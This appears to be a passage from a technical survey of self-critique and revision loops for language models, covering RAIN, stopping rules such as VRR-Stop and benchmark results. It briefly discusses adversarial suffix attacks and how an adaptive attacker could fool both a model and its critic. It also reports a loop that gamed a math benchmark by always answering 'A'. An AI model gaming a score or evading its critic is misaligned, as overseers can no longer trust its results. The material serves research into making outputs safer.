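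Resampling worked less well when the model had to choose the best attempt itself. Mirzaei drew eight attempts per problem and either took the most common answer or had the model pick the best attempt. With the 3B model on MATH-500, the most common answer was correct 69.3% of the time and the model's pick 52.0%. With the 7B model, the difference was only 1.3 points. The larger model mostly closed the gap by picking the majority answer more often. When it picked a different answer and one of the two was correct, the majority answer was usually the correct one.

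A vote needs answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used for the ibuprofen question. Mirzaei points out that without a vote, the alternative to revision may be no better than picking a draft at random, and revision could well beat that. Kim and colleagues found evidence that a good critique improves prose, but they compared kinds of feedback and didn't test whether several fresh drafts would have done as well.

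Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, investigated why revision does worse than independent sampling. They tested models that reason at length before answering, including Gemini 2.5, on competition mathematics and programming. For the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better than chains in which the model saw its earlier solutions. Asking the model to find problems in its last answer worked no better than telling it "Please re-answer", and worked worse on mathematics.

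Independent attempts benefit from a vote or a selection step, but adding the same step to the chains didn't close the gap between the two. Longer prompts weren't the cause either. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of problems per attempt with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the problem, compared with 62.2% without the code.

The best explanation for revision's weaker results was copying. When the models could see earlier solutions, they reasoned for less time and wrote solutions that were more alike. In one chain of revisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same faulty program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, and it failed the same test each time. Gu and colleagues also found that one of the Qwen models attended to the earlier solutions as it wrote the new one, whether or not those solutions were right. The comparison may be slightly unfair to revision, because it matched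 the number of solutions and the chains used less computing for each one.

Better feedback removed most of the gap between revision and independent sampling. When the models received the errors from every test, including normally hidden ones, revision caught up for two of the three. A self-critique loop has no hidden tests to draw on, though the critique may identify information that was available to the model but not used in the draft.

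One large comparison, however, favored revision over independent attempts. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models the same maximum number of tokens for either independent attempts or a chain of revisions. Revision scored higher in 43 of 45 settings, with one tie and one narrow loss. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six revisions and 30.0% with six independent attempts.

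A length limit probably explains much of this. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, and a hard competition problem can take far more reasoning than that. An independent attempt that hit the limit was lost, while a chain could continue from the unfinished reasoning. Gu and colleagues, who set no limit on reasoning, got the opposite result. Sharma and Chopra's biggest gains were also on competition mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, Kimi-K2 gained only 1.1 points with six attempts. An ibuprofen answer fits easily within 4,096 tokens, so this advantage wouldn't apply to it.

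Training can also affect whether retrying beats independent sampling. *PAG* (2025) trained a small model to check and correct its own mathematics. With one round of correction for each of eight solutions, the model did better than independent sampling with four times the budget, by the paper's count. In *ReAPO* (2026), a verifier checks a small model's first attempt, and the model receives the verdict before trying again. Independent attempts did slightly better when the budget was small, but at large budgets, retrying needed about 1.7 times fewer responses to match 2,048 independent ones. This measure counts a problem as solved if any response is right, so it assumes that the right one can be identified.

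For a model without such training, it seems best to resample when the critic can only say that a draft failed, and to revise when it can name something specific to add or remove, such as a missing kidney warning. Revisions can copy much of the earlier draft, which is a reason to start from several independent drafts and revise each one briefly.

### RAIN: rewinding within a response

RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) checks the text as the model generates it, whereas the previous two methods need a complete draft. Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the endogenous reward, published it in 2023 as a way to align a model without training or extra data.

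RAIN builds the response from segments, which are short runs of tokens, and arranges the possible segments in a tree. The root is the question plus any text that the loop has already fixed. Below it are several candidates for the next segment, and below each of those are candidates for the one after. For each segment $X$, the loop records its probability $p(X)$, a value $v(X)$ that starts at 0, and a visit count $n(X)$ that also starts at 0. One search goes as follows:

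1. Start at the root and move down the tree, each time choosing the segment with the highest $v(X) + c\,u(X)$, where

$$u(X) = p(X)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{X'} n(X')}}{1+n(X)}$$

The sum runs over all the candidates at that point, including $X$. The value $v$ favours segments that have led to good text. The term $u$ favours segments that are likely but that the loop has rarely visited, and the constant $c$ sets how strong this preference is.

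2. On reaching a segment with nothing below it, have the model judge the text so far as harmless (+1) or harmful (−1). The score is the average of two verdicts, with the option labels swapped for the second.

3. Update every segment on the path. Each one's visit count rises by 1, and its value becomes the average score of all the judged texts that pass through it.

4. Sample new candidates below the segment just judged, and return to the root.

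After a minimum number of searches, RAIN checks the most-visited segment directly below the root. If the segment's value has reached a threshold, RAIN adds it permanently to the response, and it becomes part of the root for the next round. If the search budget runs out first, RAIN adds the most-visited segment anyway, so it always returns an answer, but parts of that answer may never have reached the threshold.

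Two additions speed up the search. When the loop scores a segment, it also credits alternatives with similar meanings with a fraction of a visit at the same score. If the candidates at a given point are all alike and score badly, it samples another one.

### Two searches on a small tree

Suppose the ibuprofen answer could start with either A, "Yes, that's safe", or B, "It depends on your tablets". The model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3. The constant $c$ is 2, as in the published experiments. For simplicity, the loop makes no updates based on similarity.

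In the first search, neither segment has any visits, so $u$ is 0 for both and their values are equal. RAIN then takes the more likely segment, A. The critic rates it harmful under both labellings, so A has a value of −1 and one visit. The loop samples continuations of A and returns to the root.

In the second search, there has been one visit in total:

$$\text{A: } -1 + 2 \times 0.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{1}}{1+1} = -0.4 \qquad \text{B: } 0 + 2 \times 0.3 \times \frac{\sqrt{1}}{1+0} = 0.6$$

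RAIN chooses B. The critic rates it harmless both times, so B gets a value of 1 and one visit, and the loop samples continuations of B.

On the third search, A would be at −0.15 and B at 1.42, so the loop would choose B and judge one of its continuations. If that longer text was harmful, B's value would drop to 0, the average of 1 and −1. If it was harmless, B's value would still be 1 after two visits, and the loop could commit to B once it had run the minimum number of searches.

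RAIN works well for faults that appear as soon as the model writes them, but less well for omissions. No opening segment contains the kidney warning yet, so its absence can't lower one opening's score relative to another's. By the time the answer is nearly complete and the warning is clearly missing, the loop can no longer change the earlier text. Designers could combine RAIN with a check on the finished answer.

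### RAIN's results

The main experiments used LLaMA and LLaMA-2, open models from Meta that had no alignment training. The questions came from a dataset designed to draw out harmful answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless. Li and colleagues also compared RAIN with sampling 500 answers and having the model pick one. The last column shows how often the model and GPT-4 agreed on whether an answer was harmful. All figures are percentages.

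| Model | One answer | Own pick of 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 52 |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2 | 88.1 | 97.0 | 81 |

The 7B models recognised harm with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance, so it makes sense that choosing from 500 answers gained them almost nothing. It is less clear why RAIN still gained about 5 points. All the harmlessness figures match whole numbers of answers out of 202, which suggests that each 7B model gave only ten or eleven more harmless answers with RAIN, and chance could explain some of that. The 30B model gave about 30 more, which is much less likely to be chance. Self-evaluation accuracy kept improving with better models and reached 98% for LLaMA-2 70B.

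The 500-answer comparison may make RAIN look better than it is. If the model rated those answers on the same scale of −1, 0 and +1, hundreds of them could have tied for first place, and a finer scale might have identified a better one. Even so, RAIN took only about four times as long as ordinary generation, while the 500 answers took 500 times as long.

These 2023 results come from old models, and a current assistant would start from a much higher rate of harmless answers, leaving less room for improvement. Even then, Li and colleagues left out Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA, because it already scored near the maximum on these questions. They also measured helpfulness, which fell slightly for small models and held steady for large ones.

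Ten people who weren't authors of the study checked a sample of answers from LLaMA-2 13B without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 96.6% of RAIN's answers harmless, compared with 89.5% of the ordinary ones. GPT-4 rated slightly more answers harmless in both groups, 98.3% and 91.1%, with nearly the same gap between them.

RAIN can also work towards other standards. With a prompt about truthfulness, it raised the share of truthful answers from LLaMA-2-chat 13B from 69.2% to 74.1% on questions about common misconceptions. The improvement can be crude. In one published example, the model was asked about the effects of a circle of salt and at first described protection from negative energies. The RAIN answer removed the claim about magic but incorrectly said that salt cannot be used to make circles.

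RAIN also gave some protection against attacks that add a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request. Compared with ordinary generation, it cut the attacks' success rate from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B, but only from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B. However, the attack software had optimised those strings against the model's ordinary output, and Li and colleagues do not claim that RAIN is robust to adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a known defence. An adaptive attacker facing a self-critique loop could look for text that makes the model write something harmful and also makes the critic call it harmless.

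There is little independent evidence. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, re-tested methods of this general kind on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They reviewed RAIN but did not test it because it took much longer to run than the others.

### Later ways of rewinding

More recent methods still backtrack, but they decide differently when to go back and to what point. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that starting again is wasteful when a single toxic phrase appears in pages of otherwise good text. In *CARE*, another 2025 method, a separate guard model reads the response as it is generated, while the system holds back the last few tokens in a buffer. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the buffer, returns the model to its earlier state and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.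 The user sees only text that has left the buffer. This method is simple, but it can go back only as far as the buffer reaches, and it relies on the guard rather than the generating model's own judgment.

Where a loop restarts can affect the result. *REWIND* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics, using the model's uncertainty about the next token to choose the restart point. Restarting at the point of greatest uncertainty gave 74.2% accuracy, while going back further, to an earlier place where uncertainty had risen sharply, gave 77.6%. A random point in the same stretch of text gave 75.2%. This suggests that a mistake often starts before uncertainty peaks, so restarting at the peak may leave the mistake in the draft. Restarting at a natural break in the text also raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Uncertainty may be a poorer guide for an ibuprofen answer, because a model can leave out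 the kidney warning while showing no uncertainty.

Developers can also train a model to notice its own violations and backtrack without a search, but this training can make its ordinary answers worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) applied the data recipe from *Backtracking for Safety* and compared the resulting model with a standard tuned model on everyday requests. Gemini 2.0, the judge, preferred the backtracking model's answers only 28.2% of the time. With a different data recipe, the figure was 49.4%, so the damage seems to come from the training examples rather than backtracking itself.

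## Deciding when to stop

A self-critique loop can always produce another draft, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Existing rules are based on the score, the number of rounds, the critic's comments or the text of the drafts, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Rule | The loop stops when | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | A draft scores high enough | A high score means a good draft |
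| Round budget | It has run a fixed number of rounds | Most questions need about the same number, and later drafts are no worse |
| "No changes needed" | The critic finds nothing to change | The critic would notice a fault if there were one |
| Several passes in a row | One draft passes, say, five checks | The critic's mistakes vary from check to check |
| No further change | Successive drafts are nearly the same | A text that has settled is as good as it will get |
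| Expected gain below cost | Another round would probably add less than it costs | Designers can predict what another round will add |

Designers often combine these rules. RAIN, for example, uses a threshold together with a minimum and a maximum number of searches. Only the last rule in the table is based on what another round would probably do to the draft. That matters most for revision, because rewriting can make a good draft worse.

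### When another revision helps

Two rates describe what a revision does. The repair rate, $\alpha$, is the probability that one revision fixes a bad draft, and the damage rate, $\beta$, is the probability that it spoils a good one. If a share $g$ of drafts are good and the loop revises all of them, the good drafts afterwards are the good ones that survived plus the bad ones that the revision fixed:

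$$g' = g(1-\beta) + (1-g)\alpha$$

The change is $g' - g = (1-g)\alpha - g\beta$, which is zero when

$$g = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Another revision helps on average as long as it fixes more bad drafts than it spoils good ones. Once the share of good drafts passes the point where the two balance, another revision does harm because there are more good drafts to spoil and fewer bad ones to fix.

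If each round of revision fixes a fraction $\alpha = 0.3$ of the bad answers and spoils a fraction $\beta = 0.1$ of the good ones, the share of good answers moves toward a balance point of 0.75. A share that starts at 0.60 climbs to 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72 over three rounds, while one that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.84 and then 0.80. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.75. A model that starts at 0.60 will therefore never reach a target of 80% good answers by revising every draft.

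To measure the two rates for the ibuprofen assistant, the designers could take their 300 labelled drafts, revise each one once, and have people label the results. Suppose 30 of the 100 bad drafts become good and 20 of the 200 good ones become bad. These counts give the rates above, but with 95% intervals of about 0.21 to 0.39 for $\alpha$ and 0.06 to 0.14 for $\beta$, so the balance point could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.87.

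The critic's verdict also matters, because it changes the probability that a particular draft is good. This table uses a critic with a false acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false rejection rate of 0.1:

| Probability that the draft is good | Verdict | Probability after the verdict | Better choice at a balance point of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Reject | 0.88 | Stop |
| 0.90 | Reject | 0.56 | Revise |
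| 0.90 | Pass | 0.96 | Stop |
| 0.20 | Pass | 0.43 | Revise |

A loop that always followed the critic's verdict would make the wrong choice in the first and last rows. On a very easy question, a rejection is probably wrong, and revising is more likely to spoil the draft than improve it. On a hard question, a draft that passes is still more likely to be bad than good.

### VRR-Stop

Wu and colleagues turned this comparison into a stopping rule called VRR-Stop, after the verify-repair-repeat loops it controls. It works as follows:

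1. Start with the share of first drafts that are usually good.
2. Get eight verdicts on the current draft, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability that it is good.
3. If that probability is at or above the balance point, return the draft. Otherwise, revise it.
4. Use the formula for $g'$ to work out the probability that the revised draft is good, and go back to step 2.

To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the rule needs up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts from before and after a revision. It estimates the critic's error rates from repeated verdicts on the same drafts, without labels. If good drafts pass most checks and bad drafts pass few, the pass counts fall into two groups, and the pass rate in each group gives one of the error rates.

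Wu and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B writing, judging and revising the answers. To make revision harmful in their main test, which they call a stress setting, they altered a number or a condition in the reviser's copy of the problem. The critic and the final grading used the original. In one case, the first draft correctly gave \$75, but the critic passed it in only four of eight checks. The reviser's copy had "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", so the revision gave \$40. The critic passed this wrong answer in six of eight checks.

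| Rule, on 500 problems | Correct answers | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most of the eight verdicts are passes | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Five revisions regardless | 11.6% | 5 |

The 60.6-point gap between the last two rows is mostly due to harmful revisions. Never revising avoids nearly all of that harm, and VRR-Stop's 2.2-point lead over never revising could be chance. Most loops don't give the reviser an altered question, although a critique that misstates the question could have a similar effect.

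In a setting without the alterations, five revisions raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. VRR-Stop reached 84.5%, about 3 points lower, because it stopped early. The repair and damage rates in this setting were 0.42 and 0.02, which put the balance point at 0.95. In the stress setting they were 0.32 and 0.79, which put it at 0.29. A draft with an 80% chance of being good should therefore get another revision in the first setting but not in the second. Because the threshold depends on these rates, designers can't copy one from someone else's loop.

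The rates can also change from round to round. In the setting where revision helped, the repair rate fell from about 0.42 in the first round to 0.03 in the fifth, probably because the easy mistakes were fixed first. With constant rates, the formula predicts 94% correct after five rounds, but the actual figure was 87.5%. In the stress setting, it predicts that the share correct will settle near 29%, but the share fell to 12%. The formula seems useful for judging the next round but unreliable for forecasting several rounds ahead.

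Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when the rates change suddenly. They cut the first drafts off at 256 tokens, so that early revisions would have something easy to fix, and altered the problem from the third round onward. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds, then fell to 12% by the sixth. Fresh drafts with the same budget stayed between 47% and 85%. VRR-Stop, which used rates from the first round, finished at 69%, far above the result of running all six rounds but below the peak.

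### When the critic can't tell drafts apart

VRR-Stop failed badly when the critic's judgments carried almost no information. With Llama 3 8B in all three roles in the stress setting, the critic's discrimination, J, was only 0.03, and VRR-Stop lowered accuracy from 80.3% on first drafts to 22.3%.

The cause was a wrong estimate of the critic's error rates. The critic rejected 61% of good drafts, but the method that works without labels estimated 8%. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 problems to 8% with 300. When good and bad drafts pass at nearly the same rate, their pass counts form a single group, and the method has no basis for separating them.

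Suppose a draft from this model passes three of eight checks. At the true error rates, good and bad drafts are about equally likely to get that result, so the probability that the draft is good stays at 80%, and the loop should stop. At the estimated rates, a good draft would almost never fail five checks, so the calculated probability drops to about 0.2%, and the loop revises a draft that is probably good. The damage rate for this model was 0.94, so the revision would almost certainly spoil a good draft.

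For such cases, Wu and colleagues designed a fallback called VRR-Guard, which needs no estimated rates. The loop starts with the first draft and replaces the draft it has kept only if a new one passes at least five more of the eight checks. With the Llama critic, this gave 79.3% correct answers, close to the 80.3% from never revising. Picking the draft that passed the most checks, with no required margin, scored 45 points lower. The critic's pass counts were mostly noise, and most of the later drafts available to pick were wrong.

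Such a wide margin makes the fallback very cautious. It never replaces a draft that passes four or more of the eight checks, because the replacement would have to pass at least nine. Where revision helped, the fallback reached only 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five fixed rounds. The fallback therefore limits the harm from a bad critic but loses much of the improvement a good reviser could make.

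Designers can choose a version by measuring J on labelled drafts, as described earlier, and shouldn't rely on VRR-Stop's own estimates. A low J doesn't always do much harm. On a tool-use benchmark where J was 0.07, VRR-Stop scored 78.2%, 3 points below never revising. In simulations, estimation errors led to the wrong choice 18.3% of the time when J was low and the expected gain or loss from another round was small, compared with 1.4% when either was large.

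### Paying for another round

VRR-Stop ignores cost in all these tests and revises whenever the expected gain is above zero. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu add the price of each round. Their loop keeps the best draft it has found. Let $x$ be that draft's score, from 0 to 1, and $x'$ the best score after one more round. Let $v$ be the value of a perfect score and $c$ the cost of a round. If $V_k(x)$ is the most the designers can expect from round $k$ onwards, then

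$$V_k(x) = \max\{\,v x,\; -c + \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x')]\,\}, \qquad V_N(x) = v x$$

The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of running another round and choosing well after that. The loop has to stop at the final round, $N$, so the designers can solve the equation by working backwards from there.

The solution could in principle have a different threshold for each round. Hammar and colleagues proved that one threshold is enough under two assumptions. The first is that a better current draft never leads to a worse next result. The second is that the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. Because the loop keeps its best draft, the score can't fall, so a draft that has reached the threshold will still be there after another round. At the threshold, the loop therefore only needs to compare stopping now with stopping after one more round. It should stop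 when

$$v\,\mathbb{E}[x' - x] \le c$$

For example, suppose each round closes a fifth of the gap between the current score $x$ and a perfect score of 1, and uses compute worth 0.04 points. The loop should stop when $0.2(1-x) \le 0.04$, which happens at a score of 0.8. If each round used compute worth 0.08 points, the loop should stop at 0.6.

Hammar and colleagues tested this with three commercial models that wrote programs and then tried to make them run faster and use less memory. Over ten rounds on 50 tasks, most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose at a steady rate. The curves they fitted to these results roughly satisfied both assumptions, and they used the curves to choose a threshold for each model. On 50 new tasks, they compared these thresholds with fixed budgets of one to six rounds and with another adaptive rule. The thresholds gave the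 best balance of score and cost for every model at each of the four values they placed on quality. The best fixed budget depended on that value.

The scores in these experiments came from running the programs against tests. A program that failed scored zero, and the loop kept the earlier version. The equation has no damage rate because the loop would use the test results to discard a worse revision, wasting only that round. With a perfectly reliable score, the effective damage rate is zero and the balance point is 1.

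A self-critique loop can keep its highest-scoring draft, but the critic may give a higher score to a draft that revision has made worse. If the critic's scores kept rising while quality didn't, a stopping rule based on those scores would keep the loop running. To use the rule safely, designers would need to use drafts that people had judged to estimate $\mathbb{E}[x'-x]$, the expected change in quality from the current draft, $x$, to the next, $x'$.

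### "No changes needed"

Many loops stop when the critic has nothing to add. Yu and colleagues tested this in EvoResearcher, a loop that stops when the critic returns "CONFIRMED". They used the model deepseek-v4-flash and allowed up to three drafts.

| Test | One draft, % correct | Loop, % correct | Questions ended by CONFIRMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500 questions | 93.6 | 97.8 | 88% |
| MATH, 500 questions | 26.2 | 40.4 | 82% |
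| BBH, 100 questions | 74.0 | 74.0 | 82% |

On BBH, changing the maximum number of drafts to two or four left the share of confirmed questions between 82% and 88% and did not improve accuracy. The loop raised accuracy on the two mathematics tests by 4.2 and 14.2 points.

The result on MATH needs some caution because a single draft scored only 26.2%, while Wu and colleagues found that an older 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics solved 79.8% of a similar set of problems without revision. Many of the errors may have been unfinished answers or answers that the grading program couldn't read, which a second round could fix without improving the mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same pattern. Its score rose from 31.6% to 43.2% on MATH but barely changed on BBH.

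Yu and colleagues also recorded the critic's first verdict on 500 BBH questions. Of the first drafts, 68% were correct and confirmed, 16% were wrong and confirmed, 6% were correct but sent for revision, and 10% were wrong and sent for revision. They count 78% of the verdicts as accurate, but a critic that confirmed everything would have scored 74%. The false acceptance rate was 62% and the false rejection rate 8%, so J was about 0.30. Confirmed drafts were correct 81% of the time, only 7 points more than first drafts overall.

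The verdict still seems to have helped. When Yu and colleagues ignored it and always ran the loop to its full depth, accuracy fell on all three tests, to 97.0% on GSM8K, 36.8% on MATH and 71.2% on BBH. The BBH result is weak evidence, because single drafts on the same 100 questions scored about 74% in one session and 81% in another. But the verdict confirms 92% of right answers, so it protects most of them from needless revision, even though it also lets most wrong answers through.

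The model's stated confidence was not a useful stopping signal, because every threshold from 0.6 up ended the loop at the first draft. This halved the number of calls, but only because the model never revised a draft.

### Several passes in a row

A stricter rule requires the same draft to pass several checks. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used such a rule to produce proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes how it works. The model checks its own proof repeatedly and accepts it after five passes. If a check finds a mistake, the model fixes the proof and restarts the count, since the earlier passes were for a different text. A run ends without a proof after ten failures in a row or 30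 rounds. The pipeline makes up to 100 runs in parallel and needs only one to succeed.

If the checks are independent, five passes are very strong evidence that a proof is good. Suppose each check accepts 30% of bad proofs and rejects 10% of good ones. A bad proof then passes all five checks 0.24% of the time, and a good one 59% of the time. On a problem where one first proof in five is good, 98% of the first proofs that passed all five checks would be good. But 41% of good proofs fail at least one check and go to the reviser, which might spoil them.

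More attempts make it more likely that a wrong proof will pass five checks in a row by luck. Suppose every proof the model writes for a problem is wrong, and each check passes a wrong proof 30% of the time. About 4% of runs would then contain five passes in a row, and at least one of 100 runs almost certainly would. The actual critic was probably much stricter, because on two problems in the harder test set, every run ended without an accepted proof. A designer who uses the rule with a weaker critic should consider how many chances a bad draft gets in total, not only the five required passes.

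Like unanimous voting, the rule does little about mistakes that the critic makes every time, such as missing a danger it never learned about.

### When the text or the confidence settles

Some rules stop the loop when the drafts stop changing, without judging their quality, on the theory that further rounds would waste money. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of research papers repeatedly. Most of the edits came in the first few rounds, and the paper recommends tracking the length of the text and the number of edits as a simple way to decide when to stop.

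Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, measured changes in meaning. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If $e_t$ is the embedding of draft $t$, the distance between successive drafts is

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

The loop stops when this distance is below 0.06 twice in a row. The second check helps because the distances are noisy. They fell on average from round to round, but only about 5% of the sequences fell at every step.

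On 60 questions that required combining facts from several documents, this rule stopped after about four rounds on average and used 38% fewer tokens than always running six, with almost identical quality scores. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53%, also with no visible loss of quality, so measuring the meaning worked no better than setting a lower fixed limit. Returning the first draft saved 86% and had the highest average score of any practical rule, at 0.700 compared with 0.670 after six rounds, though that difference could be chance. Shrivastava also tried adding a judge to score every draft and stop when the score no longer rose, but the judge's calls used more tokens than the rule saved, and total use rose by 129%.

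These questions had short answers, which left little for later drafts to improve. More generally, the method can miss a short safety warning added to a draft. In Shrivastava's worked example, a draft grew from 110 words to 162 between the third and fourth rounds, but the distance between the two versions was only 0.007. Adding one sentence about kidney damage to an ibuprofen answer might therefore count as no change. The rule would also stop the loop when a text stops changing but still fails the standard.

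The model's token probabilities contain more information than its stated confidence. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that uses these probabilities to control the loop. Their method, CoRefine, measures how concentrated the model's predictions are at each token and averages the results within each of 16 successive stretches of the reasoning. The network then chooses whether to halt, rethink the current approach or try an alternative. It has about 211,000 parameters and was trained on thousands of attempts at competition mathematics, labelled as correct or incorrect.

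The whole sequence matters because early confidence is misleading. In both models that Jin and colleagues examined, wrong attempts began with slightly higher confidence than right ones and ended with lower confidence. A rule based only on early confidence would tend to stop on wrong answers. Using the full sequence, CoRefine took about 2.7 rounds per problem, and on most tests its accuracy was close to that of a vote among 20 independent attempts.

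In a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once, the final answer was correct on 87 of the 94 problems (92.6%) where at least half of the network's decisions were to halt. The same method and model averaged about 88% on the four competitions overall, so the halting signal identified answers that were only somewhat more likely to be correct. The 120 problems in this analysis also seem to include the 30% used to train the network. To use the method for medical advice, the designers would need many labelled answers and would have to check that confidence also drops when an answer omits a warning.

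### Which draft to return

The last draft isn't necessarily the best, so when to stop and which draft to return are separate decisions. In Shrivastava's experiment, picking the highest-scoring round for each question would have raised the average score by 0.115 over the last draft. None of the practical rules selected those rounds. Part of the gain is probably the winner's curse, because the same noisy judge picked the best round and scored it.

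Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, handle the two decisions separately. They studied loops that repeatedly rewrite a prompt or a set of instructions and test each new version on questions with known answers. For each test question, let $X$ be 1 if the new version fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it breaks a right one, and 0 if nothing changes. Their method treats the decision to stop as a series of bets that worthwhile improvement has ended. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for each question, multiplies it by

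$$1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest average gain worth having, set at 0.01, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The loop stops when the stake reaches 20.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and a new version fixes 4 of 200 answers but breaks 12. The stake grows to 5.4. A second round with the same result raises it to 29.5, and the loop stops. A version that fixed many answers would shrink the stake. The method opens a new set of bets each round so that early successes don't hide a later stall. When the loop stops, the set with the largest stake is used to estimate when the stall began, and the loop returns the version from just before that point. If worthwhile gains are still coming, a false alarm takes at least 20 rounds on average.

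On one question-answering benchmark, the method stopped at round 4 of a planned 40 and returned the version from round 1. This used 91.6% fewer tokens than the full run. The returned version got 82.4% of new questions right, compared with 82.0% for the version chosen by the full run. On a spreadsheet benchmark where accuracy kept improving, the method ran all 16 rounds.

A mathematics benchmark shows why it can be safer to return an earlier version. At round 16, the loop accepted instructions to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised the score because "A" was the right answer unusually often. Yin and colleagues' method would have returned the version from round 1. It had already stopped at round 8 because real improvement had ended, not because it detected the trick.

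The designers of the ibuprofen assistant could use this method to tune its standing instructions if they had a set of test questions with checked answers. They can't use it to choose among drafts of a single reply, because one reply doesn't provide 200 comparisons. Instead, the loop can keep the draft with the strongest support from the critic and replace it only when another draft beats it by a clear margin. If the best draft still isn't good enough to send when the rounds run out, the loop should return the fallback, a referral to a pharmacist.

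## Why loops stall below the standard

Suppose the ibuprofen assistant has run for several rounds and still has no draft that warns about the kidneys. The loop has stalled: it has stopped making progress or never settles, and its drafts still fail the standard. The critic may not detect that the warning is missing, or it may detect this but the model may be unable to fix it. The critic may also reject every draft, including good ones, or the revisions may change the wording without improving the answer. These causes need different remedies, and the loop's log of drafts, scores and critiques helps to tell them apart.

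| Cause | Signs in the log |
|---|---|
| The critic doesn't see the fault | Early passes, high scores, and critiques that praise or restate the draft |
| The model can't fix the fault | The same objection round after round, often beside an identical draft |
| The critic is never satisfied | A new objection every round, and rejections of drafts that people would accept |
| The revisions have no purpose | Tiny edits, or large ones that answer no objection |

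When the critic misses a fault, the log records the draft as a success, so designers need people to label some of the accepted drafts. To find out whether the critic or the revision is failing, they can have a person name the fault in a bad draft and pass that to the model as the critique. If the next draft is good, the problem was the critic, and if it is still bad, the problem is the revision.

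### Faults the critic doesn't see

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, ran a test of this kind on 34 models. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist, with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no items, and a draft passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-4.1 did the marking. Each model had five turns, the first for a draft and the rest for revisions. In one setting it got no feedback and decided for itself when to stop. In another, it was told after each turn which items it had failed. The figures are the percentage of drafts that passed:

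| Model | First draft | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

When revising without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Most of the larger models could fix nearly everything once they knew what was wrong, so their main difficulty was finding the faults. Models also stopped too soon, on average around the third or fourth turn, although fewer than a third of even the best model's answers passed.

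Revision seems to have produced little partial progress that an all-or-nothing pass rate would miss. In DeepSeek-R1's first revision, 1.4% of checklist items went from unmet to met, and 2.6% went from met to unmet.

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, closing about 70% of the gap between its scores with and without feedback. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% unaided. When models were told about only half of the items they had failed, they fixed those and mostly didn't fix the others.

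These results probably make fixing a draft look easier than it is in a self-critique loop. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item can contain part of the answer. For example, "The draft does not say that the three medicines together can harm the kidneys" identifies a gap and supplies the missing fact. The experiment therefore shows that models can use such information, but not that they already had it.

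Even so, the results support the easiest remedy, which is to give the critic the full list of criteria and any facts the model may not know.

Models do find their own mistakes on some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 improved over successive turns on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. A model can recheck a numerical answer by solving the problem another way, but it has nothing to recompute when an essay is missing a point. Gains also vary by subject. On RefineBench's law questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

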